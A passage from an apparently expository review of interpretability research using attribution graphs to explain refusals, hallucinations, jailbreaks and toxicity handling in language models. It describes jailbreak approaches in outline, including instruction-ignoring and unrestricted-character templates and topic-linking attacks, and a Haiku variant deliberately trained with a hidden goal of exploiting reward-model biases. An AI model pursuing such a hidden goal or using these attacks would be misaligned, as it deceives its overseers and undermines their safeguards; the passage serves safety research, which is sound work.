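Here f_known is the fraction of known entities on which the feature is active, and f_unknown is the fraction of unknown ones. A feature that is active on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown players would score 0.75 for players. The score for unknown entities reverses the subtraction. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the feature with the highest such minimum. A feature that was active only on known players would score low on songs, so it would not be chosen.

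The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. The "unknown" feature was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", the film title "20 Angry Men" and the song title "Turquoise Submarine". The last two examples reduce the doubt about "Batkin", because they consist of ordinary words and are unfamiliar only as titles. As a further check, the researchers tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" features were active more often on these.

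To test whether the features control refusals, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature's direction to the residual stream raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity. Removing that direction from everything the model writes to the stream reduced refusals sharply. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) showed similar but weaker effects.

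These results are good evidence for one part of the Haiku circuit. Models represent whether they recognise an entity, across very different kinds of entity, and this representation affects whether they answer. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features changed refusals in the chat model. This suggests that models learn to recognise entities before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning then connects this ability to the apology, much as Lindsey and colleagues proposed for concepts of harm.

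Ferrando and colleagues did not test whether "can't answer" features are active by default in every conversation, or whether known entities inhibit them. Their results lean against that mechanism. In Gemma, the signal for an *unknown* entity had the stronger effect, while in Haiku, boosting "unknown name" did nothing and the "known answer" features had clearer effects. The two models may well arrive at the same apology in different ways. The comparison is rough, though, because the direction added in Gemma was about twice as long as the residual stream vector, and the two studies changed different features at different positions.

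Ferrando and colleagues also found that certain attention heads in Gemma, which fetch facts about an entity from the position of its name, attend more to the names of known entities. Boosting the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the entity was known. An unfamiliar name therefore interferes with recall as well as encouraging a refusal. Because an attribution graph holds attention fixed, it could show how the name encourages a refusal but not how it interferes with recall.

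Recognising an entity is different from knowing that a particular answer is right. When Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions the model had attempted, they found another feature, active in text about undisclosed or uncertain facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 73.2%, so it would rank a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one about 73% of the time (chance is 50%). This feature is closer to what Haiku would have needed on the Karpathy prompt, but it is far from reliable.

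### Other models and other hallucinations

Few direct tests of the circuit have been done outside Anthropic. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, uses the same two names. Doubling the features specific to Jordan on a prompt about Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the most likely answer. The post treats this as an induced hallucination, but it is little evidence of a default refusal, because one would expect features that represent Jordan to promote his sport whether or not they also suppressed a refusal.

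The broadest evidence comes from a task-level study, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Some questions have no definite answer, some come with a passage that does not contain the answer, and some need several documents, one of which is missing. In the last two cases, whether the model should answer depends on the text it is given, so a familiar name does not indicate whether it should.

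The researchers scored each response by taking the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer and subtracting the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive score indicates an answer, and the score's sign matched the model's actual behaviour in 97.6% of cases. The researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP layer and trained the gates to raise the score on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open all the gates or to close them all, and kept the components whose gates resisted. The resulting circuits contained a median of 5.2% of each model's components.

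This circuit analysis covers a fairly broad behaviour without matched prompts, but it needed a label for every question and a list of opening tokens. The list relies on the same regularity in how responses begin that made "I" a usable target in Haiku. The analysis describes the behaviour on average, in terms of heads and whole layers, without readable steps such as "unknown name".

Nguyen and colleagues found a different order of events from the one proposed for Haiku. In the models they studied, contributions in favour of answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. The components that favour abstaining had little effect until after that, and their effect was often too weak. This looks more like answering by default with a late correction than refusing by default. The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because a "can't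 answer" feature could be active from an early layer and affect the output only through later ones. But they explain hallucination differently, since in Haiku something wrongly suppresses the refusal, whereas in these models the push towards refusing is too weak.

The interventions complicate the second account too. Removing the components that favour answering flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, when it should have made the models abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that these components also help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If so, "commitment-promoting" describes only part of what they do.

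*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) raises a different doubt about feature labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break down the direction that separates refusals from wrong answers, and finds features for manner of speaking, including hedging, politeness, officialese and apology, but none that marks a made-up answer. This is consistent with the idea that hallucination is a missing refusal rather than a separate process. But a feature that is active when an assistant apologises may represent the tone of an apology rather than the lack of an answer, and Haiku's "can't answer" features could be mislabelled in the same way.

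Other hallucinations fall outside the circuit. *HACK* (2025) studies cases in which a model has the knowledge to answer correctly but still answers wrongly, for example after a prompt suggesting that mediocre performance is acceptable. In these cases the "known answer" features should suppress the refusal, so the error must arise elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude such errors because they count only answers to unanswerable questions.

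A circuit for the first token also doesn't explain a false detail in the middle of an otherwise good answer. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some features to swapping one number for another, and different features to swapping one entity for another. If a model gives the wrong date in its third sentence, the choice to answer came much earlier, so a researcher would have to trace the date itself.

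## Which prompts and behaviours the graphs can explain

The refusal, jailbreak and hallucination cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues, who have the most practice at reading attribution graphs, estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the success rate is hard to quantify, and that the cases they published are a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. Their estimate is an impression rather than a measured rate, since "satisfying" has no fixed meaning and the team picked the prompts.

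A failure can be hard to interpret, too. In about half of the rhyming couplets that Haiku wrote, the researchers found features for the rhyming word that were active before the line began, which suggests that Haiku had planned the rhyme. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned a word for which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has no feature.

### What can stop a trace

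Ameisen and colleagues list seven main limitations of the method:

- The graph does not explain how the model computes its attention patterns.
- The CLT reproduces only part of the model's activity, and error nodes stand for the rest.
- Inactive features are missing, even when their suppression is the reason for the output.
- Graphs can be too complex to understand.
- Features are often more specific than the concept a researcher cares about.
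- Connections that hold across prompts are hard to interpret.
- The CLT may reach the right MLP outputs by a different mechanism from the model's own.

Missing attention, error nodes and inactive features can each stop a trace. Complexity and overly specific features mostly slow the work. A difference in mechanism is more dangerous because the trace looks successful. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues from five organisations found that in many cases error nodes were too common for anyone to trace the important circuits.

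### A scrambled request for malware

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which error nodes hide almost all of the computation. The prompt, written in randomly mixed capitals with some letters jumbled, asks Haiku for an office macro that searches for passwords and steals them, and Haiku refuses.

The graph contains refusal-related features that are active at the start of the assistant's turn. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers cannot trace the refusal to anything in the request. Haiku may have decoded the words and recognised malware, or it may have refused because scrambled text looks like a jailbreak. If the second explanation is right, Haiku would also refuse a harmless request written in the same way, as it did with the spaced letters. Researchers could test this without a graph by giving Haiku such a request.

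Ameisen and colleagues are not surprised by the result, since the prompt is unlike most text and a CLT is likely to predict the model's activity poorly there. Many effective jailbreaks disguise the input, so the CLT will tend to be at its worst on some of the prompts that matter most for safety research. The failure is at least easy to see, because error nodes appear in the graph and lower its completeness and replacement scores.

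Ameisen and colleagues suggest several remedies, including larger CLTs trained on more text, more expressive designs, training that also rewards a correct final output, further training on the kind of text under study, and a way to trace back through error nodes. Tracing through an error node would leave that step unexplained but might show what feeds into it. On GPT-2, training for the final output did not raise the replacement score. Design changes have brought modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers within a fixed total. Over 100 prompts, this raised the average replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008, compared with giving every layer the same number.

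Training the CLT further on disguised requests would probably help most with the malware prompt. But someone would have to collect those requests first, and a new kind of disguise would again be outside its training data.

### A multiple-choice answer

Ameisen and colleagues also asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered "B". This looks like an ideal case for a graph because the prompt is ordinary, the answer is correct and there is only one token to explain.

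The graph traces "B" to the letter "B" itself and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which is active on the correct option. These lead to features that promote "B" as the output, so Haiku wrote "B" by copying information from option B. The graph does not show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right answer, because the model made that choice by attending to option B rather than A or C, and the method takes the attention patterns as given.

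The researchers learned more with other methods. Holding attention fixed keeps the answer the same, so attention must control it. They also found three features that are active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and activating them on option C made Haiku answer "C". They could not tell which attention heads were involved, or whether the heads used these features directly.

The same thing happens on a much simpler prompt, in which a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the important step, in which attention finds a word preceded by "Aunt". Earlier circuit research had already explained this mechanism in small models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here. The circuit of attention heads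 that Wang and colleagues found for names has the opposite gap, because it doesn't explain the MLP layers.

A reader would also be less likely to notice the failure on the multiple-choice question than the one on the scrambled request. Only what goes through error nodes lowers the completeness and replacement scores. Fixed attention produces no error, so a graph could score well and still leave out the step that decided the answer.

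### Tracing attention through pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover some of this missing step. An attention head gives every earlier position a score, then converts the scores into shares of its attention. The score depends on the residual stream at two places: the query position, where the head is collecting information, and the key position, where it might find some. If x_q and x_k are the vectors at those positions, and W is a matrix that combines the head's learned query and key weights, then

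score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W x_k

Each vector is approximately a sum of features, so the score can be expanded into one term for every pair:

score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W v_j) + terms with biases and errors

Here a_i and v_i are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, and a_j and v_j are those of a feature at the key position. A large positive term means that this pair of features increases attention to the key position, while a negative term means that the pair reduces it.

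In an example with invented numbers, a "multiple-choice answer needed" feature has an activation of 2 at the end of the prompt, and a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 on 1945. If the head's weight for this pair is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 to the attention score for 1945. The query-side bias, which is always present, might add another 1.2 through its interaction with the "correct answer" feature, bringing the score to 4.2. If the other two options score 0 and the head attends only to these three positions, 1945 receives exp(4.2) / (exp(4.2) + 2), or about 97%, of the head's attention.

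Kamath and colleagues found something similar in Haiku. A fairly small set of heads carried the information about "B". Because of the query-side bias, these heads tended to attend to correct answers in any context, and they did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and activating them on A or C, and they report that the results supported it.

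The extension therefore shows that Haiku attended to option B because a feature marked it as correct. How Haiku computed that feature is only partly known. Haiku seems to combine features for 1945, in the context of the end of the war, with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. Beyond that point, error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

The method also explains only a position's score, while its share of attention depends on the other positions' scores too. If a fourth position in the invented example scored 6, the share for 1945 would drop from 97% to about 14%, although nothing about 1945 had changed. The fourth position's score would explain the drop. Kamath and colleagues can inspect every position's score, but have no automatic way to identify which competing positions matter.

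A researcher also needs to know which heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because an edge can span many layers, and at each one it can pass through any head or bypass them all. With 12 heads per layer, an edge spanning five layers has 13⁵, or about 370,000, possible paths. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and goes through at most one head at a time. However, this gives up the linear steps through the MLP layers that transcoders provide, so edges through an MLP are only approximate and may be hard to interpret or true only of the prompt being studied.

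### Attention and faithfulness in later work

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also tries to simplify attention, by replacing each attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at once. This is roughly equivalent to using a transcoder for an MLP layer. The method recovered cleaner versions of some known heads, including those that handle repeated text like "Aunt Sally".

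*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Across ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of attention's effect. Most of these graphs came from traditional narrow tasks, such as indirect object identification and greater-than. The graphs describe the altered model, so the approach helps with safety only if the developer is willing to deploy that version or can show that the original works the same way.

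Fixed attention was still the usual compromise in 2026. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to an image generator but treats attention as constant, and leaves explaining the attention pattern to future work as a separate and harder problem.

The evidence about transcoders themselves has become less favourable. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found many features that nearly duplicate a single neuron in the model. These "neuron features" account for around half or more of all feature activations in the late layers. To find out which features reflect the model's own computation, the researchers compared the transcoder's Jacobian (how its output responds to each small change in the input) with that of the real MLP layer. In one layer of Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is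 a perfect match. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

The other features also depended heavily on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a million-feature transcoder twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features appeared in both versions, and about half of these were neuron features. If a graph contains a feature that did not reappear, another training run might have produced a different node and label for the same prompt. Such features can still be useful. The transcoders had features for particular two-word phrases that no neuron represented cleanly, and they separated "red" from the other meanings of three neurons. But the researchers are unsure how much the model itself uses those features.

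Their results leave the question open for Haiku, because they studied base models, mostly with per-layer transcoders, and measured responses to small changes rather than the effects of interventions. They looked at only two small CLTs, where the features that relied most on cross-layer connections tended to match neurons least. They regard this as preliminary evidence that those connections are unfaithful to the model. If the connections are unfaithful, the shorter paths that make CLT graphs easier to read are partly a product of the CLT.

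### From a narrow behaviour to a narrow event

Task-level circuit analysis needs a known right answer, matched prompts, and a single mechanism shared by all the prompts. An attribution graph needs none of these, so a researcher can start with a behaviour as broad as refusal. But a graph explains only one token, so the behaviour must depend on one decisive token on the chosen prompt. The transcoder must also represent that prompt well, and active features must drive the token.

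The examples support most of this. The bleach advertisement meets all three conditions well enough, and its graph was informative. In the scrambled malware request, the transcoder failed. Suppressed features explained why Haiku did not apologise when it answered the question about Michael Jordan, but the researchers needed a second prompt to find them. The jailbreak had no single decisive token, and the researchers made nine graphs to explain it. Graphs can therefore sometimes explain a prompt that fails one of the conditions, but this takes more work and usually a hypothesis about where to look.

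The multiple-choice question meets all three conditions, with one decisive token, an ordinary prompt and active features that promote the answer, but its graph still leaves out the step of interest. A fourth condition is therefore necessary: that step must not lie in how the model directs its attention. The extension by Kamath and colleagues relaxes this condition without removing it.

It is also harder to judge in advance whether an event is narrow. A reader can tell from a description of indirect object identification that it has a one-word answer and prompts that are easy to match, but cannot tell from the text of a prompt whether attention will decide the answer or whether a suppressed feature will matter. Researchers learn this after making the graph, and sometimes only from later interventions, as with the "new sentence" features in the jailbreak. The condition on the transcoder is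 also harder to check in light of the work by Shabalin and Piotrowski, since a graph with few error nodes could still consist of features the model does not use.

Some broad behaviours, such as pursuing a hidden goal, can add specific text to a reply, and a graph can trace back from the first word of that text. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. When a user asked it for the top law schools, this version listed them and then added an irrelevant reminder to call the emergency services after witnessing a crime. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from the first word of the reminder and found features related to reward-model biases. In 50 samples taken from that point, 42% mentioned the emergency number, compared with 6% when the researchers suppressed those features.

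### Three ways to avoid a toxic reply

Avoiding toxic output was the example of a behaviour too broad for task-level analysis. A manager might ask a chat model to write a message telling an employee called Dan that he is a useless idiot.

If the model refuses outright and begins with "I apologize", a researcher can trace the first "I", as with the bleach advertisement, and has no further choice to make.

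Alternatively, the model might write a polite version, such as "Dan, I'm frustrated by the missed deadlines." Tracing the first word would not help, because an abusive message would also begin with "Dan". "Frustrated" is a better word to trace, but by then the sentence may already have been likely to turn out polite, and a different polite message might not contain the word. The researcher could trace the difference between the logits of "frustrated" and "sick", but would have to choose the rude alternative by hand, much like picking a wrong answer for a task-level score. The resulting graph would explain only one choice of word, and the politeness of the whole message might depend on many.

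The rhyming couplets give some reason to hope that a graph could explain a polite tone. If a model can plan a rhyme before the line begins, it might also have a feature for that tone that is active before the first word and affects much of the message. A graph traced back from "frustrated" could then lead to that feature. This is speculation, and even for rhymes the researchers found a plan in only about half of the poems.

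The third way is silent omission. Suppose the manager asks instead for a summary of a heated meeting in which someone called Dan a useless idiot, and the summary leaves the insult out. The omission leaves no word to trace, and the explanations of the words that do appear need not involve the insult. The researcher could choose a place where the insult might have appeared and trace the logit of "idiot" there, looking for features that lower it. But the insult could have appeared in many places, and some of the relevant features may be inactive.

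Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, call this problem the "token bottleneck". In their example, a harassment report quotes a toxic message, and the model predicts the safe word "removed". A graph for "removed" explains that prediction but not how the model recognised the toxicity. They therefore replace the target token with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The toxicity probe has a direction θ, and its score is θᵀx, where x is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. They then trace the graph back from this score instead of from a logit.

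For each prompt, Palit and colleagues made one graph for the probe and another for the next token, then removed features from the model according to which graph they appeared in. The results below are for toxicity in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters).

| Features removed | Toxicity score afterwards | Prompts where the next token changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% |
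| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% |

An ordinary graph would therefore have missed many of the features that register toxicity. The probe's graph is an advance for cases like silent omission, because the researcher no longer needs a word to trace. But it only explains how the model detects an insult, and the reason the model leaves the insult out is still unexplained. On these prompts, removing the features found only in the probe's graph never changed the next token. Removing the features found in both graphs changed it in 38% of cases, so those features are a more promising place to look for a link between detection and omission.

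Using a probe also requires some of the preparation that graphs were meant to avoid, because someone must collect examples labelled as toxic or harmless, train the classifier and choose a layer. These examples are easier to collect than a task-level dataset because they need not share a template or a one-word answer, but the result depends on what they contain. In Gemma, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal for toxicity, one responding to swear words and slurs and the other to insults about a person's intelligence or sanity. A probe that relies on such words could easily miss a threat made in polite language.

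With an attribution graph, researchers can study how a model avoids toxicity without first reducing the behaviour to one sentence template. But only an outright refusal has an obvious token to trace. For a rewording or an omission, the researcher has to supply an alternative word, a place in the text or a labelled concept, and each of these involves a guess about what the model is doing.

### Exploring without a hypothesis

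The strongest reason to use the graphs is that they can suggest explanations nobody had thought to test. A probe or a patching experiment tests an idea the researcher already has. If the idea is wrong, the researcher must come up with another and often build a new dataset for it. Lindsey and colleagues expect that forming the hypothesis will often be the hardest part and will become harder as models grow more capable.

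They also found that, when the method works, an experienced reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer, and the estimate leaves out the large initial effort of training the CLT. Even so, if three prompts in four fail and each failure also takes two hours, a researcher would spend about eight hours for each useful graph. Writing and checking the prompts for a new task-level study could easily take as long.

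The version of Haiku with a hidden goal had learned, among other habits, to add chocolate to recipes. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, it answered "Chocolate". Unexpectedly, the graph showed only a weak path to this answer from the features for reward-model biases, and stronger paths from ordinary cooking features, such as one for herbs. This suggests that training had also created a direct habit of mentioning chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

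Kamath and colleagues had a similar surprise when they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and another when they did not. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input to these heads was enough to turn Haiku's "Yes" into "No". The same heads appeared to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Kamath and colleagues had expected Haiku to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

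Lindsey and colleagues believe that their case studies uncovered mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement. They did not write down their predictions beforehand or compare the graphs with other methods in a blinded test. The refusal and hallucination studies also needed hypotheses at later stages, especially to find inactive features. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues present graphs and targeted experiments as complementary, with graphs suggesting mechanisms and experiments testing them.

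A success rate of one in four is less of a problem for someone who wants to discover how models work, because they can drop an uninformative prompt and try another. An investigator who has to explain why a model complied with one particular request cannot switch to a different one, and will often be left without an answer. For an auditor looking for hidden dangers, finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the graphs would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time. If they reveal nothing, the chance falls only to 0.075 / 0.975, or about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that a failed search with their method should make a model seem only slightly less dangerous.

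## Comparing and combining graphs from many prompts

Someone who traces one refusal usually wants to know how the model will handle other requests too, so several groups have tried to compare attribution graphs from different prompts or merge them into one. The obvious method is to make a graph for each prompt and look for features that recur. This is difficult because of feature splitting, in which a transcoder divides one concept among several narrower features, each active on only some prompts. Researchers at Anthropic looked at twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found that no single feature was active on all of them, not even one for saying "during".

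Feature splitting makes a shared mechanism look less shared than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses every request for weapons in the same way, but the transcoder has four features for "request for a weapon", one each for questions, commands, stories and code. Each feature is active on a quarter of the prompts and has an influence of 0.20 when active. The concept then has an influence of 0.20 on every prompt, but each feature averages only 0.05 across prompts, less than a generic feature for "the assistant is about to reply" with a steady 0.06. A researcher who compared graphs node by node would find different weapon features, and so see different mechanisms, in three out of four randomly chosen pairs of prompts.

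The average over SORRY-Bench refusals has this weakness because it ranked features one at a time. Training a larger transcoder does not fix this, since larger transcoders tend to split concepts more finely.

Researchers can work around feature splitting by grouping related features before they compare graphs. If they group too freely, they may give the same label to two features that both look like "harmful request" but have different effects later in the model.

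### Pairing harmless prompts with attacks

Wagle and colleagues used contrasting pairs of prompts, as the hallucination study did, but each of their pairs consisted of a harmless request and an attempted jailbreak. They made a graph of Llama-2-7B-chat for each prompt, using per-layer transcoders with 4,096 features each, and then compared the two graphs in each pair. They matched each node in one graph to the node in the other with the most similar activations, unless the cosine similarity was below 0.5.

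They then calculated four measures of how the attack had changed the graph. Three depend on counting nodes: the share without a match, the number that became much weaker, and the number that newly appeared. The fourth, path rerouting, measures how much the strongest paths in the harmless graph changed. The strength A of a path is the product of its edges, and the change in path p is

R(p) = |A_attack(p) − A_harmless(p)| / A_harmless(p)

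averaged over the 20 strongest paths. If a path has edges of 0.5 and 0.4, its strength is 0.20. If the attack lowers the second edge to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.05 and R is 0.75.

Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Path rerouting had a correlation of 0.461 with success (p = 0.010), while the correlations for the other measures were between −0.13 and 0.21 and were not significant. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks reroute the computation rather than simply switching off safety features. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the measure they call "safety suppression" counts any feature that weakens, whether or not it relates to safety. "Rerouting" is also a doubtful name for high scores. A path with positive strength that disappears scores 1. Three of the four successful attacks averaged above 1, which means that some of the harmless prompt's paths more than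 doubled in strength or changed sign.

The correlation came almost entirely from one type of attack, which starts with an innocent topic and moves to a harmful one through a linking idea. The 16 attacks based on familiar templates, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions or play an unrestricted character, all failed. Among the 11 linking attacks, the four successes scored between 0.88 and 1.49 and the seven failures scored 0.67 or less. A perfect split would happen by chance once in 330 times, but the researchers had already tried four measures, and they chose the subset and the dividing line after seeing the results.

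More worryingly, the correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258) when Wagle and colleagues reran the analysis on the same 30 pairs with graphs covering 16 of the model's 32 layers instead of the first six. A pair's score in one run was unrelated to its score in the other (correlation −0.06). The researchers blame poor transcoders in some of the added layers, and defend the original result because it came from layers with good transcoders. But they also report that the transcoders for layers 3 and 5, both in the original six, reproduced only 21% and 44% of the variation in the MLP outputs.

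The graphs also connect only features at the same token position in consecutive layers. The jailbreak of Haiku depended on whether attention combined "bomb" and "make" from different positions, and these graphs could not represent that step.

Wagle and colleagues tried to stop the four successful attacks by setting to zero the three strongest newly active features in each. The model did not refuse in any case, although the paper's abstract refers to interventions that improve robustness. The researchers suggest that attacks spread their effects over many features. That may be so, but the test was weak because the three features accounted for only about 15% of the new features' activation. It also had little bearing on the main finding, because the number of new features did not predict success and the intervention left the paths that did predict it unchanged.

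### When there is nothing to compare

Wagle and colleagues ran the same analysis on 500 more pairs in which the harmless prompt and the attack had unrelated topics, such as polar bears and hacking. Forty-two of the attacks succeeded, but path rerouting was exactly zero for all 500 pairs.

The program returned zero by default because it had no paths to compare. It compares only paths that occur in both graphs, and two prompts about unrelated subjects share so few matched nodes that no such paths existed. A pair whose paths were all identical would also score zero, so a zero can mean either that nothing changed or that the graphs had no paths in common. Here, between 87% and 98% of nodes were unmatched, which shows that the graphs had no paths in common. The result is therefore not a failed replication, in which attacks would succeed or fail without changing any paths.

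The 500 pairs are no evidence for or against the idea that successful jailbreaks change the model's paths. All the scores were the same, and a correlation cannot be calculated from identical scores because the formula divides by their spread. A null result would require scores that varied from pair to pair but did not correlate with success. The pairs do show how closely matched two prompts must be before their graphs can be compared, a requirement that single-prompt graphs had removed. Feature splitting makes comparison harder, since prompts that use the same concept may activate different features for it.

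A closer comparison would use two wordings of the same attack, one successful and one not. The "BOMB" prompt offers such a pair, because replacing one of its four words made Haiku much more likely to refuse. The two graphs would share most of their nodes, and their differences would reflect the refusal more than a change of subject.

### From single words to a whole reply

An attribution graph also covers only one token of a reply. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome both limits in *Risk and Refusal*, a study of how language models reply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. A refusal can itself be a safety failure here, because the person usually wants support rather than instructions. The researchers mostly measured the replies and experimented with refusal directions, but in a supplementary part they merged the graphs of single tokens into one graph per reply, and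 then merged those into one graph per model.

Goel and colleagues selected 20 replies that scored high for inattention, which means missing signs of risk or distress or responding to them badly. Six came from Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), seven from Llama 3.2 (1 billion) and seven from Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). Qwen2.5 had no published transcoders, so the researchers ran its replies through a related model, Qwen3 (1.7 billion), and traced that model instead.

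For each reply they chose up to ten distinctive words, ones that were uncommon in the other replies, and traced a graph for each word given all the text before it. This gave 165 graphs. Merging the graphs for one reply is straightforward because they all concern the same text, so a feature at a given position is the same node in each. Every node v has a rank r_t(v) between 0 and 1 in the graph for word t, where a low rank means high influence and a missing node gets 1. Its importance for the whole reply is

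importance(v) = 1 − (1/K) · Σ r_t(v)

where the sum runs over the K words. Suppose that K is 10 and one feature has a rank of 0.1 in two graphs and is missing from the other eight. Its importance is 1 − (0.2 + 8)/10 = 0.18. A feature with a mediocre rank of 0.6 in all ten graphs scores 0.40. The formula thus favours features that matter a little throughout the reply, and a feature that decided one crucial word could drop out of sight.

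Graphs from different replies have to be matched more loosely. Goel and colleagues pooled the 100 most important features from each reply and had OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini propose about 20 named concepts per model and assign each feature to one of them or to "other". They then added up the edges between concepts over all the model's replies. This partly solves the splitting problem, since narrow features for the same idea can end up under one name. In Llama's graph, 19 of the 21 concepts occurred in at least two replies. However, the researchers had asked for concepts that recur, which partly explains the recurrence. In addition, 240 of Llama's 640 pooled features fitted none of the concepts.

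The three model-level graphs differ:

- Gemma's graph has concepts for distress, danger and sources of help, but also features for hedging and disclaimers in five of the six replies.
- Llama's graph is dominated by the formatting of online forums, first-person stories and apologies. Concepts for depression and safety have only weak or indirect links to the output.
- Qwen's graph has a general template for supportive language, with a weak link (−0.24) from the concepts for suicide risk.

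Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can represent the risk and still write a generic reply, because other concepts shape the wording. This is plausible, but the graphs offer limited support. All 20 replies were inattentive, so we don't know whether hedging or forum style would be rarer in good ones. The weak link in Qwen's graph is also hard to interpret, because the edges have signs and a strong positive link in one reply could cancel a strong negative link in another.

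Qwen's graph is the least reliable because it uses Qwen3 as a proxy for Qwen2.5. In 32 of its 70 word graphs, the word Qwen2.5 wrote was not Qwen3's most likely word. Those graphs trace how Qwen3 computed the probability of a word that Qwen2.5 wrote. The written word was not the most likely one in only 5 of 41 graphs for Gemma and 10 of 54 for Llama.

The researchers call the graphs descriptive. They say the graphs show which concepts recur, not what causes a response, and do not explain the experiments on refusal directions, which used other models. They propose a direct test that would compare a model's refusals with matched replies in which it engaged, then intervene on the concepts that differ.

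### Automatic labels and how to test them

If a comparison depends on labels, someone has to check that they are right. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) describe a method for this that first appeared in November 2025. It labels a feature by its response to a few short prompts written for that graph, rather than by snippets from a large body of text.

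The main example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) completes with "Austin". A language model identifies the concepts involved and writes four or five probe prompts about them, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". A program then records where each feature is most active in each probe. On the original prompt, one feature peaks on the word "is" and could be mistaken for a detector of that word. On the probes it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", always shortly before "capital", so it evidently promotes "capital" as the next word.

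Fixed rules sort the features into four roles: responding to one particular word, responding to a family of related words, responding to a relation such as containment, and promoting an output. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Several narrow "Texas" features are therefore grouped together, and another researcher can see which rule grouped them.

For the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes. When every ungrouped feature counts as an error, the grouped graph has a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a published graph annotated by hand with about 20 features. The gap is mostly due to the number of features. Shuffling the 458 features among the supernodes would not change the score, so it does not measure whether the groups make sense.

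Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing the supernodes for one state, activating those for another, and checking whether the model now named the second state's capital. When they tried to switch each of the other 49 states to Texas, their supernodes produced "Austin" in 40 cases and the hand-made ones in 38. Activating the most influential features regardless of label worked in 6 cases at most. The hand-made supernodes used about 4 activated features per attempt, compared with 97 for Birardi and Paulo's.

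The researchers repeated the test on other pairs of states and on questions about books, products and paintings. The table gives the share of swaps that succeeded.

| Questions about | All groups, standard strength | Best choice of groups and strength | Random features, best strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US states | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
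| Paintings | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labels carry information, because equal numbers of random features in the same layers hardly ever produced the right answer. The random features did often remove the original answer, so an intervention that only stops a model from giving its usual answer is poor evidence for a label. The same applies to refusals, which are easier to remove than to replace with one particular alternative.

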